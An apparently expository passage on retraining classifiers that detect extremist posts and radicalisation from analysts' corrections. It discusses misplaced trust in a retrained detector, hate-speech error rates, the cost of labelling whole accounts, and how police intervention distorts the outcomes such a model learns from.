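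Judging extremist posts involves more opinion than finding faces, so asking analysts for corrections may not reduce their trust in the detector much. Some loss of trust could be useful where most flags are wrong. In the text experiments, however, all the groups thought the classifier had become more accurate over three rounds, although its accuracy had stayed at 80%. An organisation should therefore test a retrained detector rather than rely on its staff's impression that it has improved.

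### From single posts to radicalisation

The results on hateful posts apply best to detectors that flag single posts with extremist content, because the tasks are similar and a reviewer can usually judge a post by reading it. Even for these detectors, the most relevant figures in *Learning from the Worst* are discouraging. The category nearest to extremism, praise or justification of hateful groups, events and people, had only 207 entries, and the classifier misjudged 54% of them in the second round and 49% in the fourth. The error rate for threats stayed at about 18%.

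Human feedback is harder to collect for whole accounts than for single posts. A person can label 170 posts in an hour, but labelling 170 accounts would take 340 hours if each took two hours to read. Annotators can invent a misleading sentence, but they would find it much harder to invent two years of believable messages from someone who is slowly becoming more extreme, or who only appears to be.

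Retraining also needs correct answers, and these are rarely available for radicalisation. If an analyst marks a flag as wrong because the person does not seem dangerous, the correction is a prediction that may take years to check. Acting on the flag can also change the outcome. Suppose a program flags 100 people, five of whom would otherwise attack someone, and the police visit all 100 and dissuade four of the five. The records will show one attack and 99 apparent false positives. A model retrained on those records would give lower scores to people like the four whom the police dissuaded.

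The police could measure the effect of intervening by leaving a random half of the flagged people alone, but few would accept that experiment. Developers can instead ask reviewers about things they can check in the messages, such as whether the writer named a target or asked how to get a weapon. Their corrections could make a program better at finding such messages, but developers cannot learn from them whether the people who write these messages are the ones who go on to attack.
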